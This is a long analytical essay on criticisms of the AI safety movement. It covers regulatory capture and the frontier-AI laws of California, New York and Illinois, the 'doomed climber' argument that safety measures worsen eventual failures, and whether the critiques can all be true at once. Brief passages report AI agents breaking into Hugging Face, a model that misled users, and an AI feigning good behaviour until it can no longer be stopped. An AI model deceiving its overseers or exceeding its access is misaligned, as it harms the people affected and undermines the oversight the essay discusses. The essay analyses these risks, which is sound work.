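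Companies can also ask governments to wait for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado of a16z, who wants no new kinds of regulation until people understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. But developers hold much of the evidence, and without a law they can decide how much of it to publish. So a firm that accuses its larger rivals of exploiting safety rules can also use the lack of evidence to argue for delaying those rules.

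Many specialists worry more about weak rules than about harsh ones. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* is based on interviews with 17 experts, who mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen said companies influence which issues governments take up, and ten said companies influence academics.

AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the European AI Act and three international AI summits. This suggests that attempts at influence are common, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, because the paper counts reported lobbying whether or not the lobbyists got what they wanted.

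### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies in full only to "large frontier developers". Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. An official summary, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), cites an estimate from the office of the bill's author that training a model of this size costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

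Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

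A company that passes the computing test but earns less than $500 million has much less to do. It must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. The law's fines, at most $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A start-up that adapts someone else's open model seems to be exempt, because the definition covers only developers that used enough computing power themselves to pass the test.

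New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which full duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties from 2028 |

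New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the original would have stopped developers from releasing a model if they judged that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also used computing power alone to decide which companies to cover. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) describes how legislators later added the $500 million threshold, and The Machine Herald (2026) reports that they cut the highest fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. The lower fines helped the largest companies, but the threshold helped smaller developers, so a large company that wanted to use RAISE against small rivals would have had good reason to oppose the threshold.

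Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. Audits could well be the most expensive duty in any of the three laws, and the cost would be hardest on a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue.

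These laws apply to any sufficiently large developer whose models people in the three states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have in effect set a national standard.

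Critics can reasonably worry about how the laws will change. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of these models' developers may still earn too little to face the full duties. But the California law states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, so the exemption for smaller companies might not last.

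The laws' most obvious weakness is that companies write their own safety plans. California can fine a company for breaking its plan, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little. In Illinois, companies will hire the auditors who check them. Yew and Judge compare outside evaluations in AI to Wall Street's credit-rating agencies, which had an incentive to give good ratings to the banks that paid them.

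### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

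This is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic wants an all-powerful regulator to keep competitors out. If it did, it would presumably have asked for licences, or for a government that could block models more easily. The bill looks more like an attempt to replace stricter or conflicting state laws with a mild national one. Anthropic could want this for innocent reasons, since one law is simpler to obey than fifty, and smaller companies would benefit too. But if the bill had replaced Illinois's audits with something weaker, Anthropic would have used a safety law to reduce its own obligations.

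Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model has since weakened the criticism that it was not holding back. It does not answer the criticism of the proposals, because the delay is voluntary and the company can reverse it.

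### Supporters, opponents and their money

Trade associations representing large technology companies opposed SB 53, although one would expect them to support a bill that favoured those companies. The eight opponents on the official list include TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Amazon, Google and Meta. The bill's three sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, as well as labour unions and the children's charity Common Sense Media.

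The leading AI companies were less united. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to let companies comply with California's law by following federal or European rules. The final law allows something similar for incident reports if a federal rule is at least as strict. Both companies said they supported RAISE when New York's governor signed it, but also asked for a national law. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that both later publicly supported SB 315, while trade groups warned about legal liability, unclear standards and harm to open-source work.

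Self-interest could plausibly explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's support. The sponsors of SB 53 argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily, but according to the law's text, some developers report less than others. Such a law costs a company with a large safety team very little, but it forces a careless competitor of the same size to hire one. This could give OpenAI and Anthropic an advantage over other large companies without affecting start-ups. The public might also benefit, because the competitor would have to be more careful.

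OpenAI has also been in open conflict with some of the groups that campaign for these laws. In 2025 it subpoenaed several non-profits, including Encode, apparently because it suspected that Musk was behind its critics. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, as saying publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever its motives, OpenAI would be unlikely to treat these groups this way if they were its partners in a scheme to capture the government.

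Both sides now spend heavily. According to a count cited by Yew and Judge, the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. The largest campaign against strict regulation, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from donors including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Philanthropists linked to effective altruism pay for much of the safety movement's other policy work.

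For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Jacob Coxon's resignation. Many of the attacks on AI safety came from accounts tied to the White House, a16z and industry-backed groups such as Leading the Future. Others came from people with no known connection to the industry. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that supported SB 53, and he acknowledges that safety groups are also well funded. Each side can therefore accuse the other of following its donors, but his evidence doesn't show which side is right about the laws.

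### Why sincere people can still help a monopoly

Alexander points to the early warnings by the companies' leaders. He also argues that a plot to capture regulators would be "incredibly dumb", and that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted society to give more priority to safety research.

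His best evidence about Anthropic is the transcript of a discussion on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others debated how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between companies and hoped they could cooperate. His recent proposals for pacing AI closely resemble the cooperation he hoped for then. It is very hard to believe that Amodei made up the danger for Anthropic's sake.

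But a sincere person can still support a law that benefits their company. Economists' standard account of how this happens is called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in parts of the American South wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The bootleggers profited from a law that the Baptists had made respectable, and neither group had to lie about alcohol. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

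Amodei could be both at once. Someone who believes his company is more careful than its competitors will naturally think good rules resemble its existing practices, and he may find it easy to believe that a stricter rule is premature. Others in the company, especially those responsible for sales or investment, will have their own reasons to agree with him.

Alexander himself describes this sort of pressure at OpenAI. Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired, suggested in 2017 that AI companies form a coalition to prevent an arms race. Hedley remembers Brockman repeatedly asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. A company's position on a law may result from many such arguments, so one leader's sincerity is a poor guide to it.

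Not everyone in the movement wants what Petti fears. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander says he is neutral about open models and would not spend political effort on banning them now. He thinks they stay about six months behind the best closed models, which would give people some time to prepare if open models became dangerous. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, which governments would uphold by force if necessary. Howard could fairly call that a plan to concentrate power, but it would also stop the leading companies from training their next models, which makes it hard to argue that the ban would serve them.

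### When capture would outweigh the benefits

A critic who claims that the movement has done more harm than good through capture needs to show that safety rules protect the leading companies, that the movement helped bring those rules about, and that the rules do more harm than they prevent. The movement is fairly clearly responsible for SB 53, since AI safety groups sponsored and campaigned for it. There is less evidence that the law protects the leading companies. Its exemptions cover nearly every start-up, so the companies it is most likely to hurt are those that have just passed $500 million in revenue, and nobody has yet shown that it kept any of them out of the market.

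The cost of AI safety laws depends mainly on how they affect competition. Suppose ten large developers each spend $5 million a year complying with them. The laws would make up for that $50 million a year if they prevented one billion-dollar disaster every 20 years. But if they also weakened competition enough to raise prices by 1% in a market worth $200 billion a year, customers would lose $2 billion a year, and the laws would have to prevent about two such disasters annually. A critic who can show even a small effect on prices therefore has a much stronger case than one who only adds up compliance costs. Someone who expects the laws to reduce the risk of extinction could accept either cost.

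Compliance could also make AI less safe if it gave safety staff the wrong work. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines employees who need a government agency to approve their risk assessment before a launch, and predicts that badly aimed rules will reduce useful safety work. The current laws let companies choose their own methods, which limits this danger but also makes it easier for them to promise very little.

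If safety work instead helps companies avoid regulation, it allows harm that a stronger law would have prevented. A critic then has to show that governments would have passed such a law if companies had no evaluations or voluntary plans to point to. That seems doubtful, since legislators might have had less idea what to require, and California turned the voluntary plans into legal duties within a few years. Many safety groups also supported stricter bills than the companies wanted. The charge is more convincing against members of the movement who work at the companies, at least those who helped argue that binding rules should wait.

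## Could safety measures that work still make a catastrophe worse?

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) argues that many safety measures are dangerous even if they prevent accidents, because they allow AI development to continue until the systems are powerful enough for a failure to do much more harm. The three philosophers accept that AI threatens humanity. Unlike the earlier complaints, their argument doesn't depend on safety-minded people starting a race, delaying cures or distracting lawmakers from present harms, or on companies bending the rules in their own favour.

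### The doomed climber

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. She will soon fall and break a few bones if she doesn't get it, but the chalk would let her climb high enough that she might die when she falls, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

Applied to AI, the argument has three main premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen sooner or later.
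2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.

If we shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse, we shouldn't provide safety measures that we expect to have that effect. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. They do not object to safety in general, since locking a door doesn't produce more dangerous burglars and sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous the next year.

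### A worked case

Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance each year of a failure that would kill 10,000 people. A safety measure halves that chance, and its developer then runs a more powerful system, whose failure would kill 30,000. The expected deaths are

without the measure: 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,000 a year

with the measure: 0.10 × 30,000 = 3,000 a year

Suppose a safety measure halves the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure from 20% to 10%, but also leads to the use of a more powerful system, whose failure would kill 30,000 people instead of 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a year, because the damage triples while the chance only halves. If a failure of the more powerful system would kill 15,000 people instead, expected deaths fall to 1,500 a year, and the measure saves 500 lives a year on average. The break-even point is a failure that kills 20,000 people.

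People sometimes respond to safety measures by taking more risks. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies Wilde's 1982 theory to AI. The theory holds that people have a target level of risk and return to it when given a safety device. Drivers with seat belts, for example, may drive more aggressively. Seat belts still save lives if the added risk offsets only part of their benefit, and a safety measure does net harm only if the added risk exceeds the whole benefit. An AI company might take on that much risk if it watched the chance of a failure closely but paid little attention to how bad the failure would be.

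Cappelen and colleagues assume that AI grows more powerful whatever happens, so their argument doesn't depend on anyone behaving this way. Suppose a failure would kill 10,000 people in the first year, 20,000 in the second, and so on. If the chance of failure is 20% each year, the first failure comes in year five on average and kills 50,000. Halving the chance delays it to year ten on average, when it kills 100,000.

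This result also depends on how long the danger lasts. If it ended after five years, perhaps because researchers had solved the problem or governments had banned such systems, the expected deaths from the first failure would be about 17,000 without the measure and 11,000 with it. In this example, the measure reduces expected deaths if the danger lasts 12 years or less.

### Optimism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and think safety can improve faster than danger grows. The yearly risk has to keep falling, because making accidents rarer only postpones the first one. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. If it levels off at 0.1%, the chance is about 10% over a century but 63% over a thousand years.

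Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will get good enough:

- **Bottlenecking.** Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch.
- **The perfection barrier.** Safety needs precision and damage doesn't. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation.** AI may help to make AI safe, but safety and danger won't grow in perfect step, and one period in which danger is ahead could be enough.

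Using several safeguards at once helps less than it might seem if they fail in the same cases. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% gets past both, but if they miss the same behaviour, 10% does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that many safety techniques may share weaknesses, for instance if an AI pretends to be well behaved until people can no longer stop it. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that more capable AI may also strengthen safeguards.

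These points are a good reason to doubt that AI will stay safe forever, but the argument's premise is that failure is certain. Two of the three philosophers defend a weaker claim elsewhere. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate humanity's chances of survival over a few thousand years. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objected that they had not shown that very powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with people. They replied that each of their points makes successful alignment less likely, but none proves that it will fail.

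A long period causes another difficulty, which Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote. Once an AI failure would kill everyone, delaying it makes it no worse and gives people more years of life. They answer that AI might do something worse than kill us, such as torture us forever. For anyone who finds that far-fetched, the argument applies mainly to the period when people could still survive a failure.

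### Mitigation

Mitigation means limiting the damage when AI fails, so it targets the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary examples, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they think mitigation faces the same three obstacles, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a rock, but flattening them again would take extraordinary control, and deaths can't be undone at all.

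They add that mitigation can do harm by making the date of failure less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If mitigation instead produces an even chance of failure in year one or year nine, the average date is still year five, but the average damage is (1 + 81)/2, or 41 units. The arithmetic is correct, but they offer no evidence that real mitigation spreads failures out this way.

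They also concede that some measures are more like handles fixed to the rock than like chalk. Handles make climbing easier, but they also let a falling climber catch hold. She gets higher, yet her fall may do less harm, so the handles could be a great idea. This concession matters more than they suggest, because many real safety measures seem to be of this kind. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which made further work on those agents easier to justify but also gave staff a better chance of stopping the next break-in early.

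### Holism

Holists object that other things matter besides the first failure. Some think AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a gamble, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

Others hope to learn from a serious failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. That assumes the climber is just as doomed next time, which the holist denies. *Will there be warning shots?* gives an example of successful learning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers worked out what had gone wrong, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon did so. The page contrasts this with AI, which can behave in ways nobody predicted.

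The most damaging objection comes from an example in the paper itself. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be much larger.

The same is true of the worked example if failures keep happening and nobody changes course. If the damage from a failure grows by 10,000 deaths each year, the expected total over 20 years is 420,000 deaths at a 20% yearly risk of failure and 210,000 at 10%. The safety measure halves the total even though it makes the first failure worse. So the argument works only if the first failure changes what happens next, either because nobody survives it or because it persuades people to stop.

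Cappelen and colleagues partly accept this and agree that such cases need careful thought. But they reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. The loss of the village, for example, might lead the town to improve its defences.

### Accidents as warnings

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI that could destroy a small city. A safety measure stops it, so nobody sees a need to halt AI research. A few years later, a more powerful system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time. The three philosophers therefore want safety researchers to put more effort into "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or a near miss into a ban.

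Two of the published responses to *AI Survival Stories* raise doubts about this proposal. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to accept a much higher risk of serious accidents for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. They also doubt that it would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a huge one might come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning. They would rather use anger about lost jobs to build a movement for a ban, though this would mean letting automation hurt people first.

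Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that a regulator who was lax about safety in the hope of an accident would be using the victims merely as a means to help others. She adds that some dangers build up without any obvious accident. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually ran down their cash reserves, and little went wrong until the whole system was fragile.

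Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally important sense, which covers people who are expected to help and know they could have prevented the accident. This is reassuring, but it makes it harder to act on the case against effective safeguards, because an engineer who holds back a safeguard she knows would work seems to be allowing accidents in that sense.

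The events of 2026 give the proposal some support. The Hugging Face break-in was tiny compared with the loss of a city, yet OpenAI paused training and more than a thousand AI workers signed a statement calling for ways to slow down. But people who had spent years on safety helped turn the incident into a warning, through OpenAI's safety framework and by writing and signing the statement. Their work did the opposite of what chalk does, because it made an early, small failure more useful.

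### False confidence

Safety work can also backfire by persuading people that AI is safer than it is. Wei Dai makes a version of this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Some problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and governments can understand them and probably won't release an AI until they are solved. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may release the AI without solving them. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the rest.

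This argument requires leaders to overlook something, but it doesn't require failure to be certain. The climber argument does require certain failure, and it could hold even if everyone knew the exact odds. The remedies also differ. Dai thinks drawing attention to obscure problems is extremely valuable, almost as good as solving them, whereas better information would not help a climber who is bound to fall.

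Both arguments assume that developers hold back when AI looks unsafe. A reader of Dai's post doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Someone commenting on the climber argument observed that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to align AI. If developers would do so anyway, withholding safety measures would leave them with AI that is just as powerful but harder to control.

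But companies have reasons to wait. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith expects people to adjust their use of AI to how safe it is, and cites the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which led to about $20 billion in direct costs. More recently, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes misled users. Fixing that fault would presumably have allowed the release, as Dai's argument predicts. Whether this would have been harmful depends on what other faults the model had, and on whether fixing the visible one would have helped researchers find them. Paul Christiano defends his work on RLHF partly by arguing that solving easier problems prepares researchers for harder ones.

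When partial safety work backfires, that can also be a reason to do more of it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it. Weak safety rules imposed only on the specialist can make the AI less safe. Suitable rules for both the company and the specialist can make it safer and more capable than it would be with no rules, because they commit both to doing their share.

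Another reader complained that Cappelen and colleagues had ignored the safety measure that many campaigners most want, which is to stop building more powerful AI. Their argument gives no reason against stopping, because that would halt the dangerous activity rather than help it continue. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view. If they are right, the harm comes mainly from people who make advanced AI safe enough to keep developing, and the case for a halt is stronger than before.

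Schmied also lists worries that fit none of these arguments, including that activism could turn the public against AI safety, that people controlling powerful AI might be worse than AI controlling itself, and that controlling AI systems could wrong them if they matter morally.

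## Can these arguments all be true at once?

The five main arguments against the AI safety movement can't all be true, because some are true only if others are false, though others fit together well. All five depend on the movement having had a large effect on the world, and evidence of that is also useful to people who think the effect was good.

### Five arguments and five premises

The table below shows what each argument, in its usual form, depends on. "Not needed" means that the argument would still work if that point were false.

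| Argument | Catastrophe is a serious risk | The movement changed AI's timing | Direction | Faster is worse | The movement shaped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: it helped start and speed up the AI race | Yes | Yes | Sooner | Yes | Not needed |
| Delay: it holds back a life-saving technology | Not needed; stronger if false | Yes | Later | No, faster is better | Usually |
| Distraction: it draws attention from present harms | Not needed; stronger if false | Not needed | Either | Not needed | Yes, in the strongest version |
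| Capture: it helps large companies through the law | Only in some versions | Not needed | Either | Not needed | Yes |
| Climber: it makes AI safe enough to grow more dangerous | Yes, and failure is certain | Not needed | Either | Not needed; more powerful is worse | Not needed |

The race argument can rest on harms other than catastrophe. Gebru and Torres think the movement's ideas help to drive the race to build AGI, but they are dismissive of talk of an AI apocalypse. They can still argue that a faster race is worse because it means more exploited workers and more stolen data. This version of the argument works even if catastrophe is very unlikely, though the harm is then much smaller than extinction.

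The capture argument is true only if the movement has shaped policy. That holds even for the version in which companies use safety work to put off regulation, since preventing a law also shapes policy. The argument depends on a risk of catastrophe only when critics complain, as Petti does, that the rules make AI less safe, not when they object to high prices.

### Arguments that conflict

Race critics and delay critics disagree about whether the movement sped up or slowed down AI development, and about which of those would be harmful, so evidence for either side is evidence against the other.

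A critic could keep both arguments by applying them to different periods. The movement might have sped AI up around 2020, when researchers badly needed more time, and slowed it down in 2026, when more time was no longer worth the lives lost. This is possible, but it is at least as plausible that extra time was worth more in 2026 than in 2020. In that case, a movement that sped AI up early and slowed it down late would have roughly followed Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause, and both arguments would fail.

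A delay could also do harm by the movement's own standards if only safety-minded developers slowed down and careless ones took the lead. Schmied considered listing this danger but left it off the main list, partly because Anthropic has taken the lead and people now worry a little less about China overtaking the United States.

In both the race and climber arguments, safety research leads to more powerful AI, but the two conflict on whether more time would have helped. Race critics regret the lost years mainly because safety researchers could have used them. In the climber argument, failure is certain and safety measures only make it more severe, so more years of the same research would have made things worse. Someone can still accept both arguments if they wanted the time for something else, such as negotiating a ban.

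Other harms can exist together but partly offset each other. Race critics complain that the movement added competitors, while capture critics fear that its laws will remove them. If fewer competitors would mean a slower race, someone who makes both complaints has to subtract part of one harm from the other. Schmied's list similarly includes the risk of authoritarian rule, which rises when power is centralised, and the risk of misuse, which rises when power is spread out. A law that moves power in either direction therefore makes one of these risks worse. The number of harms on such a list doesn't show how much harm the movement has done.

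### Different imagined worlds

Anyone who adds up harms has to measure them all against the same counterfactual. Race critics imagine a world in which OpenAI and its closest rivals never existed, or were founded later. ChatGPT might then have appeared a year or two later. Distraction critics usually imagine the same AI boom without the talk of extinction, leaving lawmakers more time for biased software and deepfakes.

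If the movement had not sped up the AI race, as some critics say it did, lawmakers in 2023 might not have been discussing AI much, and there would have been less AI to cause present harm. Critics who say the movement distracted lawmakers from present harms have a different alternative in mind, in which lawmakers were discussing AI but paid more attention to those harms. Each comparison is a reasonable way to judge part of what the movement did, but adding the two harms together doesn't compare what happened with any single alternative.

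### The premise they share

All five arguments would fail if the movement had been a few hundred people whom nobody important listened to. This shared dependence affects how likely it is that at least one of them is right.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the movement had a large effect. If it did, the race, distraction and capture arguments each have a 40% chance of being right, independently of one another. If it didn't, all three are wrong. Each argument then has a 20% chance overall. Someone who treated them as unrelated would put the chance that at least one is right at

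1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

but the correct figure is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6³) ≈ 39%

The chance that all three are right rises from 0.8% to 3.2%, because the arguments tend to succeed or fail together.

Evidence that the movement has been influential makes both great harm and great benefit more likely, so a critic needs some further reason to think it did more harm than good.

### The chance that the effect on timing was harmful

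A numerical example can illustrate the conflict between the race and delay arguments. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the movement sped AI up overall and a 40% chance that it slowed AI down. Suppose there is also a 60% chance that faster AI development is worse, and that this is independent of what the movement did. These assumptions give four possible results.

| | Faster is worse (60%) | Faster is better (40%) |
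|---|---|---|
| The movement sped AI up (60%) | Harm from racing: 36% | Benefit: 24% |
| The movement slowed AI down (40%) | Benefit: 24% | Harm from delay: 16% |

The two harms cannot both have happened, so their probabilities add up to a 52% chance that the effect on timing was harmful. A critic can therefore be fairly confident of both premises of the race argument and still find a harmful effect only slightly more likely than not.

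If a is the chance that the movement sped AI up and b is the chance that faster is worse, the chance of harm is

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If there is a 50% chance that faster AI development is worse, the chance that the movement did harm is also 50%, however likely it is that the movement sped AI up. Even if the chance that faster is worse is 60%, raising the chance that the movement sped AI up from 60% to 90% only raises the chance of harm from 52% to 58%. All the evidence about emails, investors and chatbots concerns whether the movement sped AI up, while most of the remaining doubt is about whether faster is worse.

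The 52% chance of harm also leaves out the size of the effect. Suppose each month the movement speeds AI up counts as one unit of harm, and each month it slows AI down counts as one unit of good. If the movement would have sped AI up by 12 months or slowed it down by 2, the expected result is a loss of about 1.3 units. If it would have sped AI up by 2 months or slowed it down by 12, the expected result is a gain of about 0.7 units. The chance of harm is 52% in both cases. The figure also excludes effects unrelated to timing, such as better safety research or worse laws.

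Without the assumption of independence, two premises with a 60% chance each are compatible with any chance of harm from 20% to 100%. The chance is lowest if the premises are true together as rarely as possible, and highest if they are always true or false together.

The claims that the movement sped AI up a lot and that speeding it up was harmful probably do tend to be true together, to some extent. If chips would have kept getting cheaper whatever AI companies did, rivals would soon have caught up, and the movement can't have sped AI up by much. A long delay would also have built up an overhang of unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump in AI abilities, which makes speed look less harmful. If progress depended on the ideas and money of a few people, the movement probably sped AI up a lot, and a delay would have carried less danger of a sudden jump, which makes speed look more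 harmful.

Suppose these two cases are equally likely, and that each premise has a 40% chance of being true in the first and an 80% chance in the second. Each premise still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of harm from racing rises to 40% and the chance of harm from delay rises to 20%. The total is 60% instead of 52%.

### Counting critics

So many people have called the movement harmful that their number would be strong evidence if they had reached the same conclusion separately. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a charge, and each critic is twice as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Five independent critics raise the odds to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If all five are repeating one person, the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67%.

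Much of the internal criticism comes from a small circle. Ngo's *What just happened?* relies on Oliver Habryka's reply to Christiano for its case about RLHF. Schmied names Ngo and Habryka as sources for the worry that growth and professionalisation have made the movement less honest. Schmied also thanks the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni for pointing out two of the list's quotations from Karnofsky. In one, Karnofsky warns that almost anything touching policy has a high chance of doing harm. A reader who sees that warning in several places could mistake it for a view that different people reached separately.

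These critics know one another's work because they know the subject, and Ngo and Habryka also saw some of the events firsthand. But a second critic adds much less support if most of their evidence comes from the first.

Ngo thinks it very notable that two outside authors, Hao and Mallaby, both noticed safety arguments backfiring at the AI companies. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two friends would be, but they interviewed people from the same few companies. *What just happened?* also corrects a claim by each of them, including Mallaby's claim that Christiano favoured the aggressive scaling that set off the race.

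Some critics share funders instead of sources. Donors to Leading the Future include both a16z and OpenAI's president, so a wave of attacks from accounts connected to it is closer to one opinion than to many. Money and friendship can also keep critics quiet. Ngo recently reread an early post criticising the community's unwillingness to challenge AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI. The small number of public critics before 2022 was therefore poor evidence that the companies were doing well.

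Critics may also agree on the facts but judge them by different values. An accelerationist and a safety researcher could both believe that the movement brought AI forward by a year, but only the safety researcher would consider that harmful. Other critics agree that the movement did harm but disagree about how. If fifty people call it harmful because it sped AI up, and fifty others because it slowed AI down, at least fifty of them are wrong about its overall effect on the pace of AI.

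### Landau-Taylor's several arguments

Landau-Taylor's essay is a good test of whether one writer can use several of these arguments without contradicting himself. He makes the race argument in its strongest form, saying that the movement has "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". He also accuses it of trying to cripple AI through regulation. He thinks improving institutions would be a much better use of a career than "kneecapping beneficial technology" over fears that may never come true. He adds that the movement's members have growing influence over laws and want more power.

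The first two complaints are compatible because they concern different times. The movement could have sped AI up until 2025 and now be trying to slow it down. But he predicts that this attempt will fail. If activists convince the American government that AI is too important to leave to companies, he expects it to fund AI for military purposes, probably with the same researchers. The movement would then have sped AI up again. This forecast is compatible with the complaint about beneficial technology, because the public might still lose some beneficial products while the army gained new weapons. But he can't also count a general slowdown among the harms he expects.

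A larger difficulty is that Landau-Taylor doesn't believe faster is worse. He sees no good reason to think superintelligence is near, and he argues that without knowing when it will arrive, nobody can say whether a delay would move it to a time when governments are more or less competent. That puts b at about 50%, so the movement's effect on timing is as likely to be good as bad. He adds that if he were convinced superintelligence was coming soon, he would want it sooner, before American institutions decay any further. By that standard, a movement that sped AI up did some good, and he says the safety movement inspired the greatest AI breakthroughs of his lifetime.

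This does not make his essay inconsistent, because the race argument can be a criticism of the movement by its own standards. But Landau-Taylor doesn't think bringing AI closer is harmful, so he can't count it against the movement himself. By his own values, he can still blame the movement for wasted effort, for seeking power and for beneficial technology it may yet hold back.

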